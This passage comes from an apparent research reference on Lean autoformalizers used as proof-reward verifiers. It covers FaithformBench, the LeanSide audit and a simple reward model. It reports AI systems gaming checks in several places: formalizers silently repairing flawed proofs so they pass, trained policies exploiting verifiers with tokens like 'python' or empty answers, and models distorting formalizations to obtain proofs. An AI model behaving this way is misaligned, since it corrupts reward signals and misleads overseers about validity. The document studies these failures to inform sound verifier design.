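FaithformBench, which appeared in August 2026, applies the test to 12,784 pairs of steps. The steps come from ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions that Qwen and Llama models wrote and human experts checked for errors. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both at olympiad level). Cornish and colleagues kept the 1,179 solutions with no errors. GPT-5.2 split these into 15,082 steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relies on, so that the formalizer would also receive each step's premises. The researchers then removed 2,298 steps that only introduce notation, such as "let x = 5", since these contain nothing to prove.

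If the recorded dependencies for a valid step omit a premise, the step could become unprovable and unfairly count against the formalizer. Cornish and colleagues checked 210 steps by hand and found the dependencies correct in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. None of the mistakes they found invalidated a step.

The corruption procedure comes from *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a model will write a convincing proof of a false theorem. For BrokenMath, a language model altered advanced competition problems from 2025 to make them false, and experts refined the results. GPT-5 did best of the models tested but still treated the false theorem as true 29% of the time.

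FaithformBench corrupts one step at a time instead of a whole problem. GPT-5.2 receives a correct step and must make its claim false with as small a change as possible, leaving the premises and the surrounding text alone. The error should be plausible, like a wrong sign, a dropped coefficient or a slightly altered bound, and hard to refute at a glance. The instructions forbid obvious nonsense such as 1 = 2.

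Cornish and colleagues had three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, judge all 12,784 corruptions. On average, the judges rated 97.8% of the corruptions as effective. They are hardly independent, since GPT-5.2 wrote the corruptions and all three models were also among the formalizers under test. The human audit therefore matters more. Four annotators labelled 219 items and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had rejected a corruption that the annotator accepted, so the true share of failed corruptions is probably below 2.2%. Dropping every rejected corruption changed the benchmark's main metric by no more than 0.01 for any model on any dataset.

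The loophole is therefore small. But the judges' instructions require them to call a corruption ineffective if the faulty reasoning still leads to a correct result. In flawed proof B, the step with the false reason ends in a true conclusion, so a judge would reject it as a test item. FaithformBench therefore mostly measures what happens to false claims, not to false reasons for true claims.

### Rates and what they leave out

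Let N be the number of pairs. Cornish and colleagues define three rates:

- The false negative rate, FNR, is the number of valid steps whose translations the prover refutes, divided by N.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of corrupted steps whose translations the prover proves, divided by N.
- The autoformalization failure rate, AFFR, is the number of translations that fail, counting both versions, divided by 2N.

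They combine these into a single score, the unfaithfulness lower bound:

UFLB = FNR/2 + FPR/2 + AFFR

The halves are there because FNR and FPR each cover only half of the 2N translations. Suppose a test uses 100 pairs, and so 200 translations. The prover refutes 5 valid steps and proves 40 corrupted ones, and 14 translations fail. Then FNR is 0.05, FPR is 0.40 and AFFR is 14/200 = 0.07, which gives

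UFLB = 0.025 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.295

The UFLB is the 59 bad outcomes divided by 200. It is a lower bound because undecided statements are not counted as bad. A high UFLB is good evidence that a formalizer is often unfaithful, but a weak prover can also make the UFLB low by leaving many statements undecided.

UFLB is the wrong score for choosing a formalizer to compute a reward, because it counts failed translations and proved corrupted steps equally. A builder may reasonably care much more about one than the other, since a failed translation withholds a reward the policy may have deserved, while a proved corrupted step rewards an error. For example, suppose a second formalizer has the same 5 refuted valid steps as the first and only 10 proved corrupted steps, but 60 failed translations. Its UFLB is 75/200 = 0.375, so it ranks below the first, even though it proves only a quarter as many corrupted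 steps.

FPR is more useful because it measures how often a wrong step would pass. A step-wise reward that used the first formalizer with the same prover would accept 40 of the 100 corrupted steps. With a stronger prover it might accept more, because some of the undecided statements are probably true. A builder should therefore run the test with the same prover, number of attempts and time limits as the actual reward.

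Failed translations lower a formalizer's FPR, which complicates comparisons. A formalizer that can't write well-formed Lean for half of the corrupted steps cannot have an FPR above 0.5, even if it repairs all the rest. To measure how a formalizer handles the errors it does translate, one can divide the number of corrupted steps that the prover proved by the number it either proved or refuted. If the prover proves 20 of 100 corrupted steps and refutes 20, and the other 60 are failed or undecided, FPR is 0.20 but this second ratio is 0.50.

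### Results for eight formalizers

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained for formalization (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each) and four general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). The prover, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had two attempts at each statement. If it altered a statement instead of proving it as given, the result counted as undecided. Without that check, the prover could have introduced repairs of its own.

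All four specialized formalizers often turned corrupted steps into provable statements. On GSM8K, the easiest dataset, their false positive rates were all high. Goedel had the highest rate overall, most clearly on MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Goedel let through the most errors of the four specialized models but did best on the other measures. It had the lowest false negative rate and was the only one with a failure rate below 10% on the three harder datasets. It therefore also had the best overall score, with the lowest UFLB of the four, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald further behind.

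All four general-purpose models had lower false positive rates than the specialized ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest UFLB of all eight models and beat Goedel on every dataset, mainly because they made far fewer corrupted steps provable. The prover proved the most valid steps when Claude Opus 4.7 translated them, and refuted the most corrupted steps when Gemini 3.1 Pro translated them.

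The instructions may explain part of the gap. The prompt for the general-purpose models forbids corrections and includes two examples of false statements translated as written (one is that 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365). A builder who uses one of these models with a different prompt may get a different false positive rate.

Some failures also have little to do with mathematics. When a prompt for a specialized model was longer than 4,000 characters, Cornish and colleagues counted it as a failure without running it. Herald's short context window limited its output to 2,048 tokens.

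Comparing datasets is riskier than comparing models on one dataset. For Goedel, the shares of faithful and sycophantic pairs both tend to fall as problems get harder. A prover with two attempts will settle fewer hard statements, so a lower false positive rate on olympiad problems needn't mean that the formalizer preserved more errors.

Cornish and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.03, with at least 1,282 data points behind each figure. That margin matches a calculation that treats the steps as independent. But the 12,784 steps come from 1,179 solutions, about 11 from each, and steps from the same solution share a topic and notation. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, but not by enough to change the main rankings.

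Cornish and colleagues then repeated the test of the specialized models with a much cruder way of planting errors. A fixed set of text rules changes the last number in a step, swaps an operator such as plus for minus, or does both. If neither change is possible, the rules insert or remove a "not". The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of corrupted steps proved when these rules plant the errors instead of GPT-5.2.

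| Formalizer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Herald | −1.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

The ranking of the four formalizers stayed the same on every dataset, but the share of corrupted steps that Goedel made provable was about 9 to 11 percentage points higher on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that a strong model detects crude errors more easily and so corrects more of them. The rules also sometimes leave a step true, as in the change from 17 to 13 above, and every faithful translation of such a step adds to the count. These steps probably explain some of the increase but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the other formalizers received the same steps and their figures rose much less, even allowing for their higher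 failure rates.

A repair rate therefore depends on the errors as well as the formalizer. Changing only how the errors were planted moved Goedel's result by about ten points, so a builder should plant errors that resemble the mistakes the policy makes.

### An audit of students' mistakes

The proof-writing system *LeanSide* (October 2026) was tested on real mistakes. Its developers used it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course and had experts review every proof from 23 study sessions, together with the Lean code.

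The system first splits the student's text into minimal claims and resolves ambiguous references. A scaffolder then writes a Lean statement for each claim, and a prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds on every claim, an assembler tries to derive the theorem from them. The student then receives an English version of each Lean statement. The model that writes this version never sees the student's proof, so the student can compare the English with their own text and notice a mistranslation.

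The experts judged 1,038 steps correct and 117 incorrect, leaving out four that were too ambiguous. The system had translated 18 of the correct steps unfaithfully (1.7%) and 22 of the incorrect ones (18.8%), so it was about 11 times as likely to mistranslate an incorrect step as a correct one. A test on correct steps alone would have made the system look almost perfectly faithful.

In 12 cases the scaffolder had corrected the student's error. Typically the student had left out a transpose and so multiplied two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean includes the dimensions in a matrix's type, so if A is a 3 × 2 matrix, a statement containing `A * A` won't compile, whereas an ordinary false claim such as 2 × 54 = 118 compiles but can't be proved. The scaffolder received the compiler's error message, tried again, and produced a statement without the student's mistake. It had been instructed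 to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but it couldn't do that for these steps and also produce code that compiled.

FaithformBench would have missed this kind of repair because it had no retry loop and counted any translation that wasn't well-formed as a failure. A retry loop can turn such failures into repairs, so a builder whose reward uses one should run the planted-error test with the loop switched on.

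The figure of 22 out of 117 includes more than repairs. The 12 corrections are about 10% of the incorrect steps. The other main cause of unfaithful translation was vague or trivial wording, which the system turned into a stronger claim than the student had meant. Such a translation may well be harder to prove than the original. The experts also followed the course's marking rubric and sometimes marked a valid step as incorrect because it didn't match the expected level of detail. The steps come from 137 submissions on 50 problems, many of them revised versions of earlier ones, so the same mistake may appear more than once.

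Few of these translation errors led the system to accept a bad proof. Of the 137 submissions, 57 contained at least one wrong step and another 24 were correct but incomplete. *LeanSide* describes the rate of wrongly accepting such proofs as very low. One likely reason is that flawed proofs contained two wrong steps on average, and the system accepts a proof only if every step passes. If each wrong step in a two-error proof had a 19% chance of unfaithful translation, independently of the other, both would be mistranslated only about 3.5% of the time. Even then, the proof would pass only if both mistranslations were provable. A proof with a single error lacks this protection, and policies that already write good proofs will produce many of those.

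The strictness also leads the system to reject good proofs. It marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of them. It wrongly rejected only 4% of the correct steps that it translated faithfully, but a proof has many steps, and rejecting any one of them is enough to reject the whole proof.

Two other cases from the study would matter if the system were used to compute rewards. In one, the system accepted an incorrect step without mistranslating it. The component that splits up the text had labelled the step as a repetition of something already known, and the system doesn't verify repetitions. FaithformBench can't detect such errors because it sets aside steps labelled as needing no proof. A builder who skips verification for some kinds of sentence should plant false claims in the proof and count how many are labelled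 as one of those kinds.

In the other case, a student read the comments in the generated Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. This is much like the tautologies in FaithformBench, except that nobody had planted an error. Students generally paid more attention to the steps the system had rejected, and they sometimes missed an unfaithful translation because the system had marked the step as correct. An audit of a reward should sample accepted proofs, since false-positive rewards occur there.

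### Errors in complete proofs

FaithformBench tests individual statements, so it can't measure how often a formalizer repairs a complete proof. The step-wise method doesn't directly apply to complete proofs. Planting an error in a proof leaves the theorem unchanged and true, so the prover has no false formal statement to refute.

The builder can still check whether the Lean code compiles. Suppose the formalizer receives a correct proof of a theorem and, separately, the same proof with an error that breaks it. A faithful translation of the broken proof shouldn't compile, so if the code compiles, the formalizer has repaired or evaded the error. The error has to be in a step the argument needs, since the formalizer could drop a wrong remark that nothing depends on without affecting the proof.

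A failure to compile is harder to interpret. The formalizer may have preserved the error, or it may have failed at something unrelated. The correct proof of the same theorem serves as a control. Suppose the formalizer produces compiling code for 80 of 100 correct proofs, and for 50 of those 80 theorems the broken proof compiles too. Then it repaired or evaded the error in at least 50 of the 80 cases. In the other 30, it may have translated the error faithfully, but the failure to compile doesn't prove that it did. To confirm that an error survived, someone has to find the false claim in the Lean code and refute it separately.

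Compilation also doesn't show what kind of repair took place. If the formalizer can prove the theorem without help, it may not have used the broken proof. An empty-proof control, which gives the formalizer only the theorem, identifies the theorems the formalizer can prove alone. The theorem that n² + n is even would almost certainly be one of them, since a single lemma proves it.

The closest published test is Gui, Yang and Shi's, which uses edited proofs. Its labels don't depend on whether the code compiles, so a builder who adopts them should also record whether it does.

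Errors can survive the formalization of a complete proof. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present Pistis, a system that formalizes the proofs in Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence. In 92 propositions from the first three books, they marked 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the English translation. One proof cuts a line in half but cites Proposition I.9, which is about cutting an angle in half, instead of I.10. Pistis also refuted a model-written proof of Proposition I.5 that wrongly claims an angle is a right angle.

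These are individual cases. Mao and colleagues did not plant errors and count how many survived, so their results don't provide a repair rate. In their main evaluation, 14 reviewers compared formalizations of Euclid's own proofs and gave Pistis an average of 4.52 for fidelity to the text, against 3.68 for an earlier system. But the audit of students' proofs showed that a good record on correct reasoning is little evidence of how a formalizer handles incorrect reasoning. Pistis also relies on a person or a model to approve the match between each sentence and its formal version, and that approval would have to be automated to compute rewards for thousands of proofs.

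None of these studies measured repair during a training run, where the policy's errors change with every update. A repair rate measured beforehand applies only to the kinds of errors the policy made at the start. To keep the rate current, a builder would have to repeat the test periodically, planting errors like those in the policy's latest proofs.

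## What repaired proofs do to the reward signal

A repair rate is the chance that a flawed proof gets through. What the policy learns also depends on how many of its proofs are flawed and how often the formalizer translates the sound ones successfully. The simple model below, created for this reference as an illustration, combines these three rates. No published study has fitted it to a training run, and its numbers are examples rather than estimates.

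### A model with three probabilities

- f is the chance that the formalizer translates a valid proof faithfully and the translation compiles.
- s is the chance that the formalizer can prove the theorem unaided.
- ρ is the chance that it uses its own proof when faithful translation fails.

A valid proof can pass in two ways. The faithful translation compiles with probability f. If it doesn't, the formalizer may still prove the theorem in its own way, with probability ρs. So valid proofs pass at the rate

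a = f + (1 − f)ρs

An invalid proof has only the second way, because a faithful translation of it would not compile. Invalid proofs therefore pass at the rate b = ρs, and the gap between the two rates is

a − b = f + (1 − f)ρs − ρs = f(1 − ρs)

The policy can learn to prefer valid proofs only because of this gap. If the formalizer never substitutes a proof of its own, the gap is f. If it can prove every theorem and always substitutes its own proof when translation fails, every submitted proof passes and the gap is zero.

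Suppose f is 0.7 and 30% of the policy's proofs are valid. If ρs is 0.1, 219 valid proofs and 70 invalid ones pass out of 1,000. The overall pass rate is 29%, and 76% of the rewarded proofs are valid.

| ρs | Valid proofs that pass (a) | Invalid proofs that pass (b) | Gap | Overall pass rate | Valid share of rewarded proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 10% | 0.63 | 29% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 50% | 0.35 | 61% | 42% |
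| 0.9 | 97% | 90% | 0.07 | 92% | 32% |

The policy is equally good in all three rows, and only the formalizer's behaviour differs. Yet the pass rate triples, which would look like excellent progress on a training dashboard. In the last row, the valid share is barely above the 30% that rewarding proofs at random would give.

A much better policy could also produce a pass rate of 61%, but with ρs at 0.1, its proofs would have to be valid 80% of the time. The pass rate can even rise while the policy gets worse. If ρs rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the share of valid proofs falls from 30% to 10%, the pass rate rises from 29% to about 54%. Raising the retry limit or switching to theorems that are easier for the formalizer would raise ρs, even without a new formalizer.

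### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, an invalid proof passes only if the formalizer can prove the theorem unaided. An invalid proof can also pass if the formalizer evades the flaw, for example by declaring a false reason as an axiom, and this pushes b above ρs. Repairs that borrow from the flawed proof have the same effect, because a mostly correct argument with one bad step may give the formalizer the hint it needs to prove a theorem it couldn't prove alone.

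The model also uses one value of ρ for valid and invalid proofs. But a formalizer might use up its attempts following a long, detailed argument, yet ignore a vague one and prove the theorem directly. If f is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2 for valid proofs and 0.6 for invalid ones, valid proofs pass 44% of the time and invalid ones pass 60% of the time, so the reward favours invalid proofs. This case is hypothetical, but an audit that used only flawed proofs would miss it.

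Finally, the model treats validity and provability as independent, although a theorem that is easy for the formalizer is probably easy for the policy too. For example, the theorems might be split equally into an easy set and a hard set. On the easy set, half of the policy's proofs are valid and the formalizer can prove 90% of the theorems unaided. On the hard set, both figures are 10%. With ρ = 1, the averages match the middle row of the table, but 51% of the rewarded proofs are valid instead of 42%, because most of the flawed proofs are in the hard set, where the formalizer can rarely replace them.

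### What happens in a group of eight

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which all eight proofs earn the same reward. If the overall pass rate is P and the eight outcomes are independent, such a group occurs with probability P⁸ + (1 − P)⁸, which is about 7%, 2% and 52% for the three rows of the table.

At ρs = 0.9, more than half of the groups have zero advantages, nearly always because all eight proofs passed. The policy may still change on those groups because the penalty for drifting away from the reference model remains, as Xin (2026) notes in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*

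The 2% is more misleading, because a builder who tracks how many groups have mixed rewards would think ρs = 0.5 the healthiest of the three settings, although most of the proofs it rewards are invalid. This metric misleads even more early in training, when valid proofs are rare. If 5% of proofs are valid and the formalizer never repairs anything, about 75% of groups have identical rewards, almost always zeros. At ρs = 0.1, only 32% of groups do, so training no longer seems stalled, but only 28% of the rewarded proofs are valid.

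Mixed groups also give a weaker training signal as ρs rises. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a verifier that makes random errors and finds that the expected advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ. J, known as Youden's index, is the pass rate of good answers minus that of bad ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the present model J is f(1 − ρs), so the difference in advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.72 to 0.26 down the table. This difference drops fivefold while J drops ninefold, because GRPO divides by σ, which shrinks when nearly everything passes.

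### Why the errors do not average out

When a verifier makes random errors, a flawed proof that passes one check may fail the next. Over thousands of updates, training still favors valid proofs as long as they pass more often than flawed ones.

A formalizer's errors are more consistent, because whether it can prove a theorem unaided depends mostly on the theorem. If it can, and always falls back on its own proof, every flawed proof of that theorem passes. For n² + n, flawed proofs A and B would both get a reward of 1, and so would a blank page. Sampling sixteen proofs instead of eight, or training for another epoch, only repeats the error.

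Suppose ρ is 1 and the formalizer can prove exactly half of the theorems. Every proof of those theorems passes. On the other half, 21% of proofs pass, all of them valid. The pass rate (61%) and the valid share (42%) match the middle row of the table, but 58% of groups have identical rewards instead of 2%.

In this extreme case, every false-positive reward falls in a group where all eight proofs passed, so its advantage is zero. Repair therefore wastes half of the theorems, but the reward signal from the mixed groups is correct because only valid proofs passed there.

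When the formalizer repairs some flawed proofs of a theorem but not others, the repaired ones get a positive advantage. The selection is probably not random. Proof B, where only the reason is false, needs a smaller change than proof A, where both opening claims are false. If proofs like B pass and proofs like A fail, the policy learns to write more flawed proofs like B.

Xin measured how far errors cluster within groups, using rule-based checkers that compare final answers with a key. In 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers then carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. Between 65% and 67% of the groups had identical rewards, compared with the 9% to 10% expected if outcomes were independent. Xin cautions that differences in difficulty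 between problems would produce a similar pattern even with a perfect checker, and the study doesn't separate this effect from clustered checker errors. These checkers also err mainly by rejecting correct answers. The result is good evidence against assuming independence within a group, but builders can't apply the measured correlation to a formalizer.

### Experiments with random errors

Most research on faulty verifiers concerns final answers and computer programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by its false-positive rate (b in the notation used here) and its false-negative rate (1 − a). The paper assumes that both rates are the same for every problem and every answer, and acknowledges that real verifiers often violate this assumption.

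Someone who knows both rates can correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces each reward r with (r − b)/(a − b), which on average equals the reward a perfect verifier would give. In the model with f = 0.7, a pass then receives a reward of 1.43 whatever ρs is, while a failure receives −0.16 at ρs = 0.1 and −12.9 at ρs = 0.9. At the higher value, the few failures dominate the update, and a valid proof that fails by chance receives a severe penalty. The second correction needs only the false-negative rate and avoids the division, so its updates are less erratic.

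Subtracting an estimated repair rate from every reward has no effect in GRPO, because normalization within each group undoes any uniform shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update, bypassing that normalization.

One test used a verifier set to accept 20% of wrong answers and reject either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though the verifier was more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones in every format. With the two corrections, the score rose to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections worked even though the rate of rejecting correct answers varied, but every wrong answer had the same 20% chance of passing. With a formalizer, that chance may be near 0 on one theorem and near 1 on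 another.

Rad and colleagues are more optimistic about uncorrected training. In their analysis, bad answers eventually disappear whenever J is positive, and noise affects only how long this takes. They reproduced the threshold at J = 0 by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. Applied to the model above, their analysis implies that training at ρs = 0.9 would start about five times as slowly as at 0.1 but eventually reach the same result.

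*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives two reasons to doubt that outcome. First, Rad and colleagues' result holds only when training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J. Second, false positives do more harm than the theory predicts. At J = 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

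*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a setting that matches the middle row of the table, with a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 15%. The peak unit-test reward was 0.886, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. If repairs were random, even a formalizer that let through half of all flawed proofs might do little damage. However, each figure comes from one run, both with the same random seed, and peak rewards don't show what happened later in the runs.

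The same paper also used language models as verifiers, whose mistakes are not random. Gupta and Joshi report that training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, while training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871.

### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the problem and on what the policy wrote. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly, and built particular mistakes into the verifier. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, much as random errors did, but systematic false positives did lasting harm.

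In one experiment the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly everything earned a reward and the model stopped improving. This is probably the experiment closest to silent repair. A formalizer that fixes small flaws accepts proofs that are nearly right, and once the policy reliably writes such proofs, writing better ones doesn't increase its reward.

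In other experiments, a single word in the answer was enough to earn the reward. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the word appears at the start of training and whether answers containing it tend to be correct. A policy that learned to provoke repairs by leaving out its argument would resemble the "python" case. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a language-model judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted.

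The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict how well the models turned out. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct value, the verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse. A planted-error test before training is therefore not enough to determine which of two formalizers will do less harm.

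These mistakes were artificial, and the verifier made them on every problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors that are specific to particular tasks, much as a formalizer's ability to prove a theorem depends on the theorem. MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, comes with about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks with those tests as the reward, and separately with about a hundred extra tests per task replacing the original ones. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

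The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained on them was 0.20 points behind the model trained on stronger tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. An audit of all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly rewarded confirmed bugs in about 48% of them (the extra tests have faults of their own). The share of such programs did not grow from its level in the first training steps. Zhang infers that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests.

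This is the best available evidence that persistent, task-specific errors can be fairly harmless. But it comes from short runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale. The weak tests still rejected many wrong programs, whereas a formalizer that can prove a theorem may accept every proof of it, however flawed.

Zhang could also predict where false positives would occur by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the rewards wrongly given in training. Running a formalizer on empty proofs of the training theorems might allow a similar prediction.

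Applying these results to informal proofs is still an inference. A false positive in these experiments is a wrong answer or a faulty program, whereas a silent repair rewards bad reasoning about a true theorem. The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### When repair does little harm

Repair is not a problem if the builder only wants to know whether a statement is true, since any Lean proof of a correct formalization settles that. Cornish and colleagues likewise say that silent correction may help with theorem proving, though not with checking a chain of reasoning.

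This defence works well when the policy chooses the statement, for example by answering a question with a number that the formalizer then builds into a theorem. If the formalizer states the theorem correctly, it can't prove a wrong answer, however capable it is. A higher ρs then helps correct answers pass and leaves wrong ones at zero. Chen and colleagues' system is an example, since it formalizes the most common answer and ignores the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks after training with this system, against 35.56 after training with the true answers. The defence fails when the theorem is fixed. All eight proofs are about the same true statement, so a reward for truth would give each of them a 1 and the policy would learn nothing.

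Substitution also lets some valid proofs earn rewards they would otherwise miss. In the model, the formalizer fails 30% of valid proofs without substitution, but only 3% at ρs = 0.9. A builder mainly worried about valid proofs getting zero reward might accept some false positives in exchange, but at that setting 68% of the rewards go to invalid proofs.

Some flaws are only slips, such as a miscopied sign that the rest of the argument doesn't depend on. Most mathematicians would forgive such a slip, so a formalizer that corrects it comes closer to their judgment than one that fails the whole proof. If 50 of every 70 flawed proofs in the middle row of the table contain nothing worse than a slip, and the builder is willing to reward those, the share of rewarded proofs that are acceptable rises from 42% to 83%.

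That is less of an improvement than it sounds, because 80% of the policy's proofs were acceptable to begin with. The reward still hardly distinguishes good proofs from bad ones, because the formalizer in this example repairs slips and serious errors equally often. A formalizer that repaired every slip and nothing else would be close to ideal, though it would give the policy no reason to stop making slips.

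Published cases include both minor and serious flaws. A lenient marker might accept the missing transposes in the *LeanSide* audit, but the bad Minerva drafts that Jiang and colleagues examined were often too flawed for even a lenient marker to accept.

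## Whether a stronger formalizer repairs more

Switching to a better formalizer may improve a reward that performs badly, depending on what the new formalizer does better. It may translate valid proofs more accurately, prove more theorems on its own, or more reliably leave errors uncorrected when told to. A new model may improve at all three at once, but not all of these improvements make the reward better.

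### Three abilities

In the model from the previous section, better translation raises f, more proving power raises s, and more obedience lowers ρ. The gap between the pass rates of valid and invalid proofs is f(1 − ρs). The table starts from an invented formalizer and changes one or more of its abilities.

| Formalizer | f | s | ρ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
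| More accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Better at proving | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| More obedient | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| More accurate and better at proving | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Better at all three | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.83 |

Higher accuracy widens the gap unless ρs is 1, and more proving power narrows it unless ρ is 0. The formalizer in the fifth row translates and proves better than the one in the first row, so it would rank higher on most leaderboards, but its reward separates valid from invalid proofs less well.

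Making the formalizer more obedient matters little while it is a weak prover. Lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the gap only from 0.63 to 0.69 when s is 0.2, but from 0.54 to 0.83 for the formalizer in the fifth row. Once ρs exceeds 0.37, even a formalizer that translates every valid proof perfectly does worse than the starting point.

In step-wise formalization, even a stronger prover can't prove a false statement, so the risk depends on how often the formalizer turns a false step into a provable statement.

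### Goedel and the frontier models

The main evidence that stronger formalizers repair more comes from FaithformBench, where Goedel did best of the four fine-tuned formalizers on valid steps but also let through the most errors. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the better a fine-tuned model was at formalizing correct reasoning, the more likely it was to correct errors silently.

Four models are very few to base a general rule on. Goedel may also have made more repairs partly because it produced more usable output of every kind. The other three formalizers failed to produce well-formed Lean more often than Goedel, which lowers their repair rates. Goedel also had the most pairs in which the valid step was proved and the corrupted one refuted.

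Comparing two ways of planting errors avoids this problem, because the formalizer and the original steps stay fixed. With the cruder, rule-based errors, Goedel's share of proved statements on the harder datasets rose by 9 to 11 percentage points, and its share of refuted ones fell by almost the same amount. Its shares of failed and undecided translations changed by no more than 0.3 points, so Goedel wasn't just producing more usable Lean. For roughly one step in ten, it wrote a false statement when the error was subtle and a true one when the error was crude.

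The size of this shift also roughly follows the overall ranking of the four formalizers. On the same datasets, the rate of refuted statements for StepFun, which ranked second, was 3 to 5 points lower under the text rules, while the rates for Kimina and Herald changed by less than 2 points. This fits Cornish and colleagues' explanation that strong models correct more crude errors because they notice them more easily. Although this extrapolates from a single model, a formalizer that is better at mathematics may then come to repair subtle errors as readily as Goedel repairs crude ones, unless something else stops it.

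All four general-purpose models repaired less than the fine-tuned ones, even though Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, had the most valid steps proved. This is the main evidence against a simple link between strength and repair. A model can evidently be accurate on correct mathematics without correcting most of the errors it receives.

Why the general-purpose models did better is less clear, because they differed from the fine-tuned ones in several ways. They are much larger and have longer context windows, and nobody had fine-tuned them specifically to write Lean statements. They were also the only ones whose prompt forbade corrections. It also told them to expect a compiler error when a statement is false and not to try to prevent it. (Lean would in fact accept a false statement ending in `sorry`, but the sentence still tells the model that it doesn't have to make the mathematics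 work.)

Cornish and colleagues don't report running the general-purpose models without this prompt, so their results can't be used to separate the effect of the prohibition from the effects of size and training. A builder could easily test this by running one model on the same corrupted steps with and without the prohibition. If the repair rate rises sharply without it, the low rate depends on the model following that instruction, and a prompt that also asks for code that compiles may raise the rate again.

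The third difficulty is that the formalizer writes only statements in this test, not proofs. The test therefore doesn't use its ability to prove theorems, and it gets no benefit from making a statement provable. A formalizer of whole proofs has to produce code that compiles, and a frontier model may well be able to prove the theorem on its own. Frontier models' low repair rates on single statements are therefore encouraging for step-wise rewards, but they don't show that ρs is low for whole proofs.

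### When the same model also writes the proof

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) comes closer to this situation. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model that controls the translation would distort it to get a proof. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with some premises in English and a conclusion that might be true, false or uncertain. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem and try to prove it or its negation. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error messages and could revise it, with three attempts in all. Kim and colleagues call a distortion formalization gaming when it allows a proof that a faithful formalization would not.

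In the first arrangement, the models wrote everything in one pass. When they could choose their answers freely, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. Kim and colleagues then told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for each of two opposite answers. A faithful formalization should allow at most one of the two proofs. The models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and condition. After the researchers removed faulty problems from one of the two datasets, the models seldom proved both answers.

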